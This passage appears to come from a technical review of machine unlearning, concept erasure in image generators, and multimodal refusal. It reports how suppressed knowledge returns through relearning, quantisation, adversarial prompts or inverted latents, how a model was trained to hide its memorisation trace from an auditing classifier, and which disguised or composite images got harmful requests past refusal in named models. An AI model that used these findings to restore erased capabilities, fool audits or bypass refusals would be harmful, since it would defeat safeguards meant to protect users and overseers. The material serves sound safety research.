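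*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) avoids training such an expensive baseline by using invented facts, which no model can have learned in pretraining. Researchers can also fine-tune one copy of a model on such facts and leave another without them. But knowledge from brief fine-tuning may not be stored like knowledge from pretraining. Rupa and Andy trained a classifier to recognise texts that Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining, and it performed at or barely above chance on a string they had added by fine-tuning. Results on facts about invented authors may therefore be a poor guide to what a model learned about virology in pretraining.

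A randomly initialised network is a weaker substitute because it hasn't learned any language. It will usually learn new facts more slowly, which makes the unlearned model's speed look more impressive than it is. Models trained on data with the topic filtered out are much closer to the right baseline, provided the rest of their training matches the unlearned model's.

### Dominant and minor components

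Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They applied principal component analysis to the model's activations on the forget set. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and each of the many minor components accounts for little.

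They then followed the activations through unlearning and relearning. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models, and let $v_k$ be the direction of component $k$. The recovery ratio is

$$\frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\; v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\; v_k\rangle}$$

which is 1 if relearning fully reverses the change along $v_k$ and 0 if it reverses none of it. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along dominant components. The recovery ratios for those components were often above 0.9, much higher than for the minor ones.

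On their account this happens because many texts share the dominant directions. Each retraining example pushes the activations along them in roughly the same way, so the pushes add up. A simplified analysis, which treats the network as nearly linear around its starting weights, gives a recovery ratio after $n$ steps of about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, n}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $c$ is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of the change along a dominant component, they reverse only about 2% of it along a component with a hundredth of the variance. By this formula the minor component would also reach 90%, but only after 1,000 steps, so it delays the attacker without stopping them. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even unlimited retraining can't reliably restore minor components, because the pushes from different examples cancel out. They don't claim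 that their linear analysis captures everything a real network does.

Their method, minor component unlearning, subtracts the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts on the remaining ones. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of feed-forward networks perpendicular to their original outputs. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters dominant components out of the gradient. The table gives accuracy on the withheld cybersecurity questions before and after relearning. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions.

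| Version | RMU | MLP Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 28.7% → 54.6% | 27.3% → 55.8% |
| With minor component unlearning | 28.8% → 53.9% | 26.0% → 52.0% |
| With CIR | 28.0% → 50.5% | 20.2% → 37.2% |
| With both | 31.7% → 43.3% | 25.9% → 31.6% |

For MLP Breaking, most of the gain comes from CIR. The new method makes little difference on its own but adds to that gain. With both, relearning restored only 18% of the lost accuracy, compared with 94% for the basic version, and the model's MMLU score was 64.7%, down from 65.1% originally. The gap between accuracy before and after relearning also shrank, from 17.0 points with CIR alone to 5.7 with both, but this overstates the improvement because about half of the reduction comes from higher accuracy before relearning.

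A control supports the claim that the dominant directions are special. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted 32 middle-ranked or random directions, accuracy after relearning was 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as with CIR alone. The biology results are less consistent. Subtracting only the top two directions raised accuracy after relearning to 36.7%, from 29.7% with CIR alone, whereas subtracting four or more lowered it to between 24% and 26%. Not subtracting the average activation also gave a worse result than CIR alone. The distinction between dominant and minor components seems useful, but a developer would have to tune the method for each topic and test every version by relearning.

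### Reading what remains

Relearning tests take time and depend on the training settings, so some researchers look for leftover knowledge directly in the activations. Goel and colleagues apply the information decomposition described earlier to two sources, the activations of the original model and those of the unlearned one. The target is whether a text belongs to the forget set. They call the information available from both sources residual knowledge, and estimate it by training a linear classifier on each model's final layer while penalising differences between the two classifiers' predictions.

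On TOFU, with Llama 8B, they found:

| Method | Forget quality | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO (a simpler NPO) | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Forget quality measures how closely a model's outputs match those of a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. SimNPO and RMU have about the same forget quality, but SimNPO leaves nearly twice as much residual knowledge. The retrained model serves as the baseline, and its near-zero residual knowledge makes the other measurements much easier to trust.

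Goel and colleagues then ran both of Łucki and colleagues' attacks. Residual knowledge rose with attack success, with coefficients of 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.45 to 0.56 for removing a direction. The coefficients were lower in every case for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data. Goel and colleagues call these numbers correlations in one place and regression coefficients in another, so they are better evidence that a link exists than of how strong it is.

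The audit measures whether the model still registers that a text came from the forget set, which is at most one bit, but not whether the model can answer questions about the text. The estimate is also a lower bound, so it can show that information remains but not that it is gone. RMU had the lowest reading of any unlearning method, yet Xiao and colleagues' test recovered 90% of the cybersecurity accuracy lost to RMU. The two studies used different data, but the contrast is reason enough not to conclude from a low reading that unlearning succeeded.

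Rupa and Andy found a similar trace with a different kind of classifier, trained on some memorised sequences and tested on others. They took a small network that had memorised nine secrets and tried to remove the secrets by distillation, training the network to imitate a second network, the teacher. The teacher had seen the same prompts with a fresh random ending each time, so it had memorised none of the secrets. After distillation, the probability of recalling a secret fell to about 0.00003, and the network predicted other text as well as before. But the classifier could still separate memorised prompts from others 92% of the time, compared with at most 66% in the teacher.

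So the network behaved like one that had never learned the secrets, but it differed internally. This difference doesn't imply that anyone could extract the secrets. When Rupa and Andy removed the direction used by the classifier from one layer of Pythia-70M, the model's recall of memorised texts barely changed. The trace that the classifier detects is therefore at least partly separate from recall, and it may show that the model once memorised something without showing what.

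After they trained Pythia-70M to hide the trace, a new classifier put every test sequence in the wrong class. An auditor could mistake this 0% accuracy for complete erasure, but flipping the classifier's answers would make it 100% accurate.

The detector in *The Geometry of Ignorance* needs neither the original model nor any retraining. It takes a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, swaps the name for an unfamiliar one, and subtracts the second question's activations from the first's. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. Peleg and colleagues compared questions about Harry Potter with questions about TOFU's invented authors in ten models. On a measure of scatter that runs from 0 to 2, the invented authors scored higher in every model, by 1.2 on average. Some of that gap may come from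 the subject matter, because the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, whereas TOFU is about many unrelated people.

They then applied five unlearning methods to three models and attacked the results. Gradient ascent reduced the overlap between one model's answers and the correct ones to zero but left the scatter almost unchanged, which suggests that the knowledge survived. Scatter was an ambiguous predictor of recovery, though. On one measure, more scatter correlated with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (−0.51). On other measures, more scatter correlated with greater recovery from an optimised string of text (0.45) and from steering the activations (0.48). No measure reliably predicted the results of the fourth attack, which tested whether texts had been in the training data. None of the four attacks used relearning. The detector may help an auditor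 decide which models to examine further, but it isn't yet enough to certify a model as safe.

### A thin mask or a second copy

Fast relearning has two possible explanations. Unlearning may have left a single store of the facts almost intact and made only a small change that keeps them out of the model's output, which retraining reverses. Or the model may have held several copies of each fact, of which unlearning damaged only some, and retraining connects a surviving copy to the output. Only the second explanation involves redundant storage, and the speed of recovery doesn't show which one is correct.

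For the common unlearning methods, the evidence favours masking over surviving copies as the explanation for relearning. Retraining a model on one group of facts also restores a second group that was not in the retraining data, as expected if a single shared change suppressed both. Surviving copies could produce the same result only if a shared repair reconnected them all. The recovery ratios also point towards masking, since activations return most of the way to their original values along the dominant components. A model that used a second copy instead could answer correctly without reversing the change made by unlearning.

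Rupa and Andy also mention earlier work in which quantisation alone reversed unlearning. Quantisation rounds a model's weights to fewer digits, usually to save memory. It adds no facts and involves no training, so any knowledge it brings back must already have been in the weights. A natural explanation is that unlearning had changed many weights so little that rounding erased the change.

There is also some evidence of copies. Rupa and Andy trained eight small networks on one secret each and edited only the attention heads that causal tracing had linked to it. The edit suppressed the secret in four networks, where it covered at least nine heads, and failed in the other four, where it covered one to five. The secret may have survived in heads that the narrower edits missed. But Rupa and Andy acknowledge that the length and strength of the editing varied along with the number of heads, so either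 could explain the result.

In a cleaner experiment, researchers would first identify the components that the original model uses to recall a set of facts. They would then make the model unlearn those facts, retrain it on other facts until the first set returned, and ablate the components they had identified. If the model could no longer recall the first set, it would be using the original components again, and if it still could, it would have to be using another route. The researchers would also need to run the same ablation on the original model, because backup components might preserve recall there too.

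Testing in another language avoids retraining. Suppose a model unlearns a topic from English text and then answers questions about it in Spanish. The tester has supplied no facts and changed no weights, so this would be rerouting in the sense used earlier, and clear evidence that the unlearning left a pathway open. It would not show whether the Spanish question reached the same store along a path that the mask doesn't cover or reached a separate Spanish copy. Suppressing the English answers in one instance of the model and the Spanish answers in another, then comparing how far each edit spread, would help to distinguish these possibilities. Goel and colleagues and Peleg and colleagues worked only in English, so their results can't show how much knowledge existing methods leave accessible through other languages.

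A model that writes out its reasoning before answering might state a supposedly forgotten fact in that reasoning and then leave it out of the final answer. A test that scores only the answer would count this as success. But the fact's appearance in the reasoning doesn't prove that the model still stores it, because the model may have deduced it from knowledge it was supposed to keep. Checking this would require asking the same questions of a model that reasons equally well but was never trained on the forget set. If that model also works out the fact, better unlearning of the forget set isn't the remedy, because the fact follows from knowledge the developer chose to retain.

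## Tests of image generators with several encoders

Many newer image generators have backup pathways by design because they read each prompt through several text encoders, whereas in language models researchers usually have to search for such pathways. An ideal test would edit one encoder at a time and measure how much of a concept the others still convey. The two most relevant studies instead tried to cover every text pathway at once, so their results mainly show how well a developer can cover them all.

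### How a prompt reaches the image

Stable Diffusion 1.4, a common testbed for erasure methods, has one text encoder, a version of CLIP. Its image network starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At several layers, cross-attention brings information from the text embeddings into each part of the image. The embeddings stay the same throughout.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 has two versions of CLIP as well as the much larger T5. It uses joint attention, which puts text and image tokens into one sequence and updates both at every layer. FLUX.1 uses its two encoders, CLIP and T5, in different ways. As Chavhan, Chadwick and colleagues (2026) explain in *NanoFLUX*, T5 supplies a vector for every token, and these vectors join the image tokens in joint attention. CLIP supplies a single pooled vector $p$ for the whole prompt. The network combines $p$ with a vector $t$ for the current denoising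 step, and uses the result to rescale and shift its activations $h$:

$$h' = \gamma(t,p)\odot \mathrm{norm}(h) + \beta(t,p)$$

This adjustment, called modulation, applies the same scale and shift across the whole image, so the CLIP route seems better suited to overall properties such as style than to object placement.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, explain why methods built for the older design transfer poorly. Many edit the cross-attention layers, but joint attention has no separate layers of that kind. Some also use the similarity between words' embeddings to choose which concepts to protect, which works badly with T5 because it encodes whole sentences. The researchers found that the three words closest to "nude" in T5's vocabulary were "lean", "deer" and "girl". T5's output for a prompt is also about 18 times as large as CLIP's, so searching for adversarial prompts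 during training takes a great deal of computation.

Fan and colleagues also tried blocking FLUX's attention to the word for an unwanted concept. The concept disappeared for simple prompts but returned when they misspelled the word.

But older methods sometimes work. Kumar and colleagues applied one called unified concept editing (UCE), which computes new attention weights directly, to Stable Diffusion 3.5. After the edit, a classifier no longer recognised the target object in 84% of images, a better result than their own method's. Some older measuring tools transfer worse than the methods do. A style classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 was right only 2% to 6% of the time on images from newer generators, so Kumar and colleagues used LLaVA, a general vision-language model, instead. Two human raters agreed with each other on 89 images, and LLaVA agreed with them on 84 of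 those.

### Replacing the layer before the image network

Kumar and colleagues' method, BLOCK, acts on the layer that converts text embeddings into the form the image network uses. They replace this layer with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer but represents each token with a long list of features, only 32 of them active at a time. To remove a concept, they find the features that are active on the words naming it. They pair each such feature $i$ with a feature $\pi(i)$ that is active on an empty token, and change its output vector to

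$$w_i' = \frac{z^{\varnothing}_{\pi(i)}}{z_i}\,w_{\pi(i)}$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activity on the concept and $z^{\varnothing}_{\pi(i)}$ is its partner's activity on the empty token. Multiplying each new vector by $z_i$ and adding them up gives the output for an empty token, so the image network receives no word at all.

The match is exact only if the features are as active as they were when Kumar and colleagues measured them. The encoders mix information between words, so in another sentence the same word can activate these features by different amounts or activate different features.

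Kumar and colleagues report "unlearning accuracy", the share of images in which the classifier doesn't recognise the target. This can be high without any edit. LLaVA recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of unmodified FLUX images, which would already give an unlearning accuracy of about 68%. It is more informative to compare how often LLaVA recognised the concept before and after the edit:

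| Generator | Style recognised | Object recognised | Ring-A-Bell attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% → 30.4% | 94.3% → 32.0% | 58.1% → 25.2% |
| FLUX | 31.8% → 11.4% | 95.3% → 6.8% | 28.4% → 15.6% |
| Infinity, 2 billion parameters | 38.8% → 13.2% | 95.6% → 8.8% | 36.5% → 21.2% |
| Infinity, 8 billion parameters | 63.2% → 14.6% | 96.4% → 9.8% | 56.3% → 19.8% |

Infinity is a generator that builds an image from coarse to fine, and Ring-A-Bell is a tool that optimises prompts to bring back a suppressed concept. BLOCK helps in every case, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the object still appears in about a third of the images when the prompt simply asks for it.

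Kumar and colleagues call the replaced layer a "single, unavoidable intervention point" in the main text, but their appendix describes two places where text can enter. Every generator they tested has a layer that converts the token embeddings. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX also have a small network that processes the pooled text vector for modulation, and the team found that they had to replace this network too. The second replacement would have been unnecessary if one layer were a complete bottleneck. The appendix gives no figures where it reports the need for this replacement, so it isn't clear how much of a concept the pooled vector carried when they edited only the token layer.

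Infinity fits the claim better. It has one text encoder, a version of T5, and replacing the token layer was enough. The model still has a second connection to the text, because it builds its first token from a pooled text embedding. Kumar and colleagues left this connection alone because the model uses that token only at the start and doesn't depend on it later. In the earlier graph, this path goes around the token layer, so the layer isn't a cut, but the path seems nearly inactive.

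The remaining failures probably come from concepts that pass through the edited layers rather than from another gate. FLUX has lower rates after editing than Infinity in every column of the table, whereas Infinity should do best if extra gates were the main problem. Concepts missing from the training data are one likely source of failure. Kumar and colleagues trained a transcoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on five styles and tried to remove ten. Unlearning accuracy was 71.2% for the styles in the training set and 52.6% for the others, compared with about 38% in the unmodified model.

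They also describe the edit as non-removable, even for someone who has the weights, because it becomes part of the generator. That makes it harder to undo than a separate filter, but anyone with a copy of the original generator could restore the original layers.

### Aligning every encoder

Farashah and colleagues edited the encoders themselves, using the training method behind the bound derived earlier. To suppress nudity, they trained on 250 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt that asks for nudity and a similar harmless one. They then tried adversarial prompts from three attack tools and counted an attack as successful if NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, flagged the image.

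| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 93.2% → 1.2% | 43.3% → 5.4% | 67.9% → 12.2% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.1% → 0.0% | 38.0% → 6.3% | 72.2% → 48.1% |
| P4D | 86.4% → 2.2% | 47.1% → 10.7% | 58.7% → 13.2% |
| Average | 92.6% → 1.1% | 42.8% → 7.5% | 66.2% → 24.5% |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, editing all three encoders lowered average attack success from 42.79% to 7.49%. That is about 18% of the original rate, compared with about 1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The extra encoders may explain the difference, but the two generators also have different image networks, so this comparison can't isolate the encoders' effect.

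The tests may also be too easy for the newer generators. Ring-A-Bell was designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Farashah and colleagues also used that model for their attacks with full access to the weights. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to develop attacks specifically for the newest generators. An attacker who optimised a prompt against all of a generator's encoders at once might do better than these figures suggest.

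Farashah and colleagues also showed, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, that a concept can return by several routes even through a single encoder. Their method normally aligns the embeddings at every word of a prompt. When they aligned only the words that name the concept, attack success rose from 1.2% to 28.3% with MMA-Diffusion and from 2.2% to 7.0% with P4D. Attention had copied information about the concept to other words, where the image network could still use it. This information can reach only later words in CLIP but every word in T5, so an edit aimed at the concept's own words may miss more of it in T5. Such copying could also explain some of BLOCK's failures, since BLOCK chooses its features from the words that name the concept.

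For artistic styles, Farashah and colleagues used a perceptual distance called LPIPS to measure how much the images changed. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, erasing Van Gogh's style changed images requested in that style by 0.46 and images in other artists' styles by 0.26. The edit was therefore partly selective, but a changed image may still look like a Van Gogh, so these results are weaker evidence of removal than the nudity tests.

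### The remaining failures on FLUX

Farashah and colleagues copied the edited CLIP and T5 encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX, whose two text encoders have the same architecture, without training anything for FLUX. Ring-A-Bell attacks still succeeded 48.10% of the time. An unedited text encoder can't explain this, because both of FLUX's had been replaced.

Some of the attack success measured with NudeNet is error. Farashah and colleagues found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs among the images that NudeNet had flagged. They then rated the same images with LlavaGuard, a model that judges whether an image as a whole is unsafe. By this measure, the attack's success rate was 16.46% after the edit, down from 46.84% for the original FLUX. The reported percentages fit a set of 79 images, so the drop would be from 37 images to 13. For the other two attacks, the LlavaGuard rate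 after the edit was below 1%.

But LlavaGuard may be too lenient. It rated only 11.5% of the original FLUX's MMA-Diffusion images as unsafe, whereas NudeNet flagged 67.9%. The true rate for Ring-A-Bell is uncertain without human labels for the whole set, but it is probably well below 48%.

Imperfect alignment is the simplest explanation for the rest. If the alignment were also perfect for Ring-A-Bell's prompts, the earlier bound implies that FLUX would produce nudity for them no more often than for harmless prompts. Running the harmless prompts through FLUX would measure that rate. If it is low, the edited embeddings of Ring-A-Bell's prompts must still differ from those of the harmless prompts in some way that FLUX can use. The training set contained only 250 pairs, so unusual prompts could plausibly still produce distinctive embeddings. The results don't show whether the remaining signal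 travels through CLIP, T5 or the combination of the two.

### Testing one encoder at a time

To test whether each encoder can stand in for the other, researchers would need to compare four versions of the same generator: unedited, with only CLIP edited, with only T5 edited, and with both edited. Suppose a style appears in 90% of images from the unedited version, 85% with CLIP edited, 60% with T5 edited and 5% with both edited. The separate edits lower the rate by 5 and 30 points, but editing both lowers it by 85. A drop so much larger than the 35-point sum would be good evidence that either encoder can produce the style when the other is edited.

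Neither Farashah and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues report such a comparison. Lee and colleagues' transfer of an edited CLIP into FLUX, described at the start, provides only one of the three edited versions.

The nearest evidence comes from work on making FLUX smaller. Chavhan and colleagues fixed the modulation in FLUX.1-Schnell, a fast version of the generator, at average values taken from sample images, so CLIP's pooled vector no longer affected the picture. A score that predicts human preferences changed by only 0.01 from its original 11.45. They concluded that the pooled vector adds little to what T5 already provides.

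Redundancy could explain both this result and Kumar and colleagues' finding that they had to edit the pooled gate, although the two seem to conflict. Chavhan and colleagues left T5 intact, so it could supply whatever CLIP would have added. Kumar and colleagues had already altered the token route when they found that the pooled vector mattered. The weaker encoder in the earlier two-encoder example behaves the same way. The studies also measured different things, and a general image-quality score might barely change even if one style or object depended heavily on CLIP.

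### Routes that avoid the prompt

TEA and BLOCK change only how a generator processes text, but image-editing tools also let users start from a picture. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether erased concepts return this way, comparing three erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of animal and vehicle. UCE edits the cross-attention weights, erased stable diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the image network to steer away from the concept, and Receler adds small modules trained against adversarial prompts.

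Besides written prompts, Weng and colleagues tried two kinds of input made from reference pictures. For a learned embedding, they kept the generator frozen and trained the vector of an invented word until it led the generator to reproduce the picture. For an inverted latent, they ran the denoising process backwards from the picture to find starting noise that leads back to it. They made each kind of input with either the erased generator, which requires access to its weights, or the original one. The table shows how often a detector found the erased concept.

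| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, made on the original | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, made on the erased generator | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, made on the original | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent and empty prompt, made on the erased generator | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

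The erasure method Receler was trained against adversarial prompts and resisted them, but it did not resist inverted latents, so this training gave little protection against attacks by another route. In tests with access to the weights, the erased concept also appeared more often when the prompt was empty than when it named the concept. This makes sense if the erasure acts mainly in response to the name.

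The earlier guarantees for text encoders assume random starting noise, so they don't cover inverted latents, which are made from a picture of the concept. Inverted latents have a high success rate mostly because they resupply the concept. Even a generator never trained on airplanes might reconstruct one from a latent made from a picture of it. Inverting pictures of things the original generator can't draw would show how much of the effect comes from the latent alone.

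Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, called IRECE, that works during generation. It uses attention maps to find the region $M$ of the latent $x$ that matches the erased concept, and at one chosen step replaces that region with fresh noise $\xi$:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot \xi$$

For latents inverted on the erased generator, with an empty prompt, this defence greatly reduced how often the concept appeared, but it still appeared in 35.1% of images for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. The defence also depends on a network that can still recognise the concept well enough to locate it, and someone running the generator on their own computer could skip the extra step.

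### Redirected guidance and destroyed knowledge

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the generator can still draw the concept, but the edit redirects prompts for it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the generator unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. The experiments cover ten objects and three artistic styles on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

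They tried to recover each concept in several ways. They used a learned embedding, and they had the original generator complete the first 10 of 50 denoising steps before the generator with the concept erased finished the image. They also added extra noise during generation to see whether the image would return to the erased concept. The table gives the share of images that a classifier assigned to the right concept.

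| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing an image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD, image network | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
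| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

RECE repeatedly edits the attention weights to remove embeddings that could bring back the concept. The task-vector method trains the generator to draw the concept more often, then moves its weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains against them. All seven methods look successful with an ordinary prompt, and their results differ only with the other inputs.

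Learned embeddings succeeded much more often after UCE than after gradient ascent, where they succeeded only 0.6% of the time. This suggests that UCE left most of the ability to draw the concept in place. A learned embedding contains information from pictures, so it could have resupplied the concept, but if the embedding alone were enough, it should also have worked after gradient ascent. The comparison isn't perfect, because gradient ascent also made the generator worse at drawing unrelated things.

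The extra-noise test gives the generator no picture or optimised input, so whatever it recovers must come from the generator itself. Lu and colleagues ran the test several times and kept the image that best matched the concept, which raises the success rate, but the 22% to 31% recovered from UCE and the two versions of ESD is still fairly direct evidence of rerouting. They also tested whether a generator could fill in a masked part of a picture. The classifier recognised the concept 62% to 69% of the time for every method, but this result is harder to use because the classifier was given the whole picture, including the parts that already showed the concept.

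Lu and colleagues don't treat the two mechanisms as strictly separate. A model erased with STEREO withstood learned embeddings and extra noise, but it produced the erased concept in 21.2% of images that the original generator had started. The three methods that best resisted recovery also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, scoring 52% to 60% on them, compared with 70% to 75% for the other methods.

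By this distinction, TEA redirects guidance, because it leaves the image network frozen. BLOCK does much the same, since it replaces only the layers through which text enters. Either could in principle block every written prompt without stopping the generator from drawing the concept from a suitable latent or a partly finished image. Someone with the weights of a generator such as FLUX could also try to restore the concept by fine-tuning the generator on pictures of it. Liu and Zhang (2025) used a similar approach in *Erased or Dormant?* to revive concepts that UCE and ESD had suppressed in other generators.

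## Comparisons of text, image and audio inputs

Many language models now accept images and speech as well as text. Developers usually build these by attaching an encoder to a language model already trained to refuse harmful written requests. Whether the combined model refuses the same request when it arrives as an image or a recording depends on how far that training carries over to the new type of input.

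### How pictures and speech reach the language model

A vision or audio encoder $E$ turns a picture or recording $v$ into a list of vectors. A small network called a connector, $C$, converts these into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for words. The model then reads them in one sequence with the vectors for the written words $w$:

$$[\,C(E(v)),\ \mathrm{emb}(w)\,]$$

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs for connecting images to a language model. LLaVA-1.5 converts each of the image's vectors separately, while InstructBLIP first compresses any image into 32 vectors. IDEFICS keeps the image out of the text sequence and adds cross-attention layers throughout the language model that let the text positions attend to the image.

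In all three designs, the language model writes the answer, so text and image requests reach the same network. But the connector can produce vectors that no word produces. Refusal training on text teaches the model how to respond to words, but does not ensure that it responds the same way to these other vectors.

### One request in two forms

In a paired comparison, researchers give a model the same request in two forms, so a difference in refusals can't come from the topic. *MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 972 pairs from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set. Each pair presented a harmful request once as text alone and once as text with a picture.

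| Model | Refused in writing | Refused with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% |

The average refusal rate for the first four models, which are open, fell by 31.61 percentage points, from 57.5% to 25.9%, a relative drop of 55%.

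The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. The two LLaVA models refused fewer than 5% of the requests with pictures in this test. In a later test on 772 requests from the same set, Zhang and colleagues report refusal rates of 25% and 29% for the same models with no defence added, so the rates must depend heavily on how each team prompted the models or scored the replies.

A picture might also express a request less clearly. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether the two versions of each harmful request had the same intent, and the answer was yes for 97% and 98% of the pairs. GPT-5.4-mini also sorted the replies that weren't refusals. On average, 61% addressed the harmful request, 31% partly addressed it and 7% were off topic. They conclude that the models understood the requests and still failed to refuse.

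However, the sorted replies seem to be small samples. LLaVA-1.5 did not refuse about 966 requests, but its percentages are consistent with a sample of 118 replies, and LLaVA-NeXT's with a sample as small as 16. A reply can also address a harmful topic without giving real help. In the later test, Qwen2.5-VL refused only 37% of requests, yet a safety classifier rated 86% of its replies harmless. Most replies in the check were on topic, but this does not show that the models had registered the requests as harmful.

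### Which pictures weaken refusal

Adding a picture does not by itself disable refusal. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models and had another model judge the replies. On GPT-4o, the written request alone succeeded 1.3% of the time. It never succeeded with a harmless, unrelated picture attached, but it succeeded 28.4% of the time with a composite picture from a published attack. The other models, except GLM-4.1V-Thinking, followed the same pattern. These results are compatible with the paired comparison, where the picture could carry part of the harmful content.

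The models also differed greatly in which kinds of picture they resisted. The table gives attack success rates.

| Content of the picture | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain written text | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
| Disguised written text | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| Composite of many tiles | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
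| A scene that supplies context | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

GPT-4o never failed on plain text but often failed on disguised text, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble only with composites. If a general weakness with images explained all the failures, the models would probably rank more consistently. Disguise might also weaken refusal of purely written requests, so the failures on disguised text may have little to do with vision.

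Chen and colleagues then varied the pictures while keeping the harmful instruction the same. They attributed an effect to one property only if no other measured property changed, and just one result met this standard. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing scenes related to the request with unrelated scenes of the same kind lowered attack success by 12 points. The other four models showed no significant effect.

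Varying the number of distinct distracting regions made no detectable difference in either model tested, but changing only the padding and borders was associated with a 19-point gap on Gemma 3 4B. Judges can disagree by about 10 points, so small differences between image types mean little. Measures of visual detail didn't reliably separate attack tiles from harmless photographs, so a filter based on them would probably fail.

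### Text-derived refusal directions on pictures

If pictures bypassed refusal entirely, a refusal direction computed from text should be useless on them. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed such a direction $\hat r$ from written requests and applied it to pictures in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5. They amplified whatever component an activation $h$ already had along it:

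$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\hat r^{\top}h)\,\hat r$$

At most layers, the models then refused harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, but at one layer Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the harmless pictures.

The cause was a component common to all pictures. Harmful and harmless pictures alike produced activations that pointed towards refusal, and amplification strengthened both. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the common component by averaging the activations $\mu$ for randomly coloured images, then measured each picture's position from there:

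$$h_c = h - \mu$$

The representations of harmful pictures now pointed towards refusal, and those of harmless pictures pointed away from it. The final method steers only when $\hat r^{\top}h_c$ is positive, and it increased Qwen3-VL's refusals of adversarial video requests by 59.4%. It uses no harmful pictures or videos, so the models must already have contained most of what they needed to refuse.

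Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on harmless requests with pictures. When they pushed the activations along a refusal direction derived from text, the four open models refused 68% to 92% of these requests. An equal push in the opposite direction produced at most 8% refusals, and a perpendicular one at most 18%. They also estimated how far an activation must move before a model refuses, and measured the share of harmful requests whose activations passed that threshold. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of written requests and 43% of those with pictures passed it, compared with 32% and 0% in LLaVA-1.5.

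These results are consistent with pictures triggering the refusal mechanism too weakly. But steering shows only that the later layers can still produce a refusal. The earlier comparison of 11 kinds of refusal showed that directions that look interchangeable under steering can behave differently when researchers ablate them. Although the direction carries over between text and pictures, Zhang and colleagues had to estimate a separate threshold for each.

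*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakening in two Qwen models. In its plots, harmful requests conveyed through images lie closer to harmless requests than harmful text requests do. This evidence is weaker because the plots use t-SNE, which doesn't reliably preserve distances between groups.

### Representation shift, missing data and diluted intent

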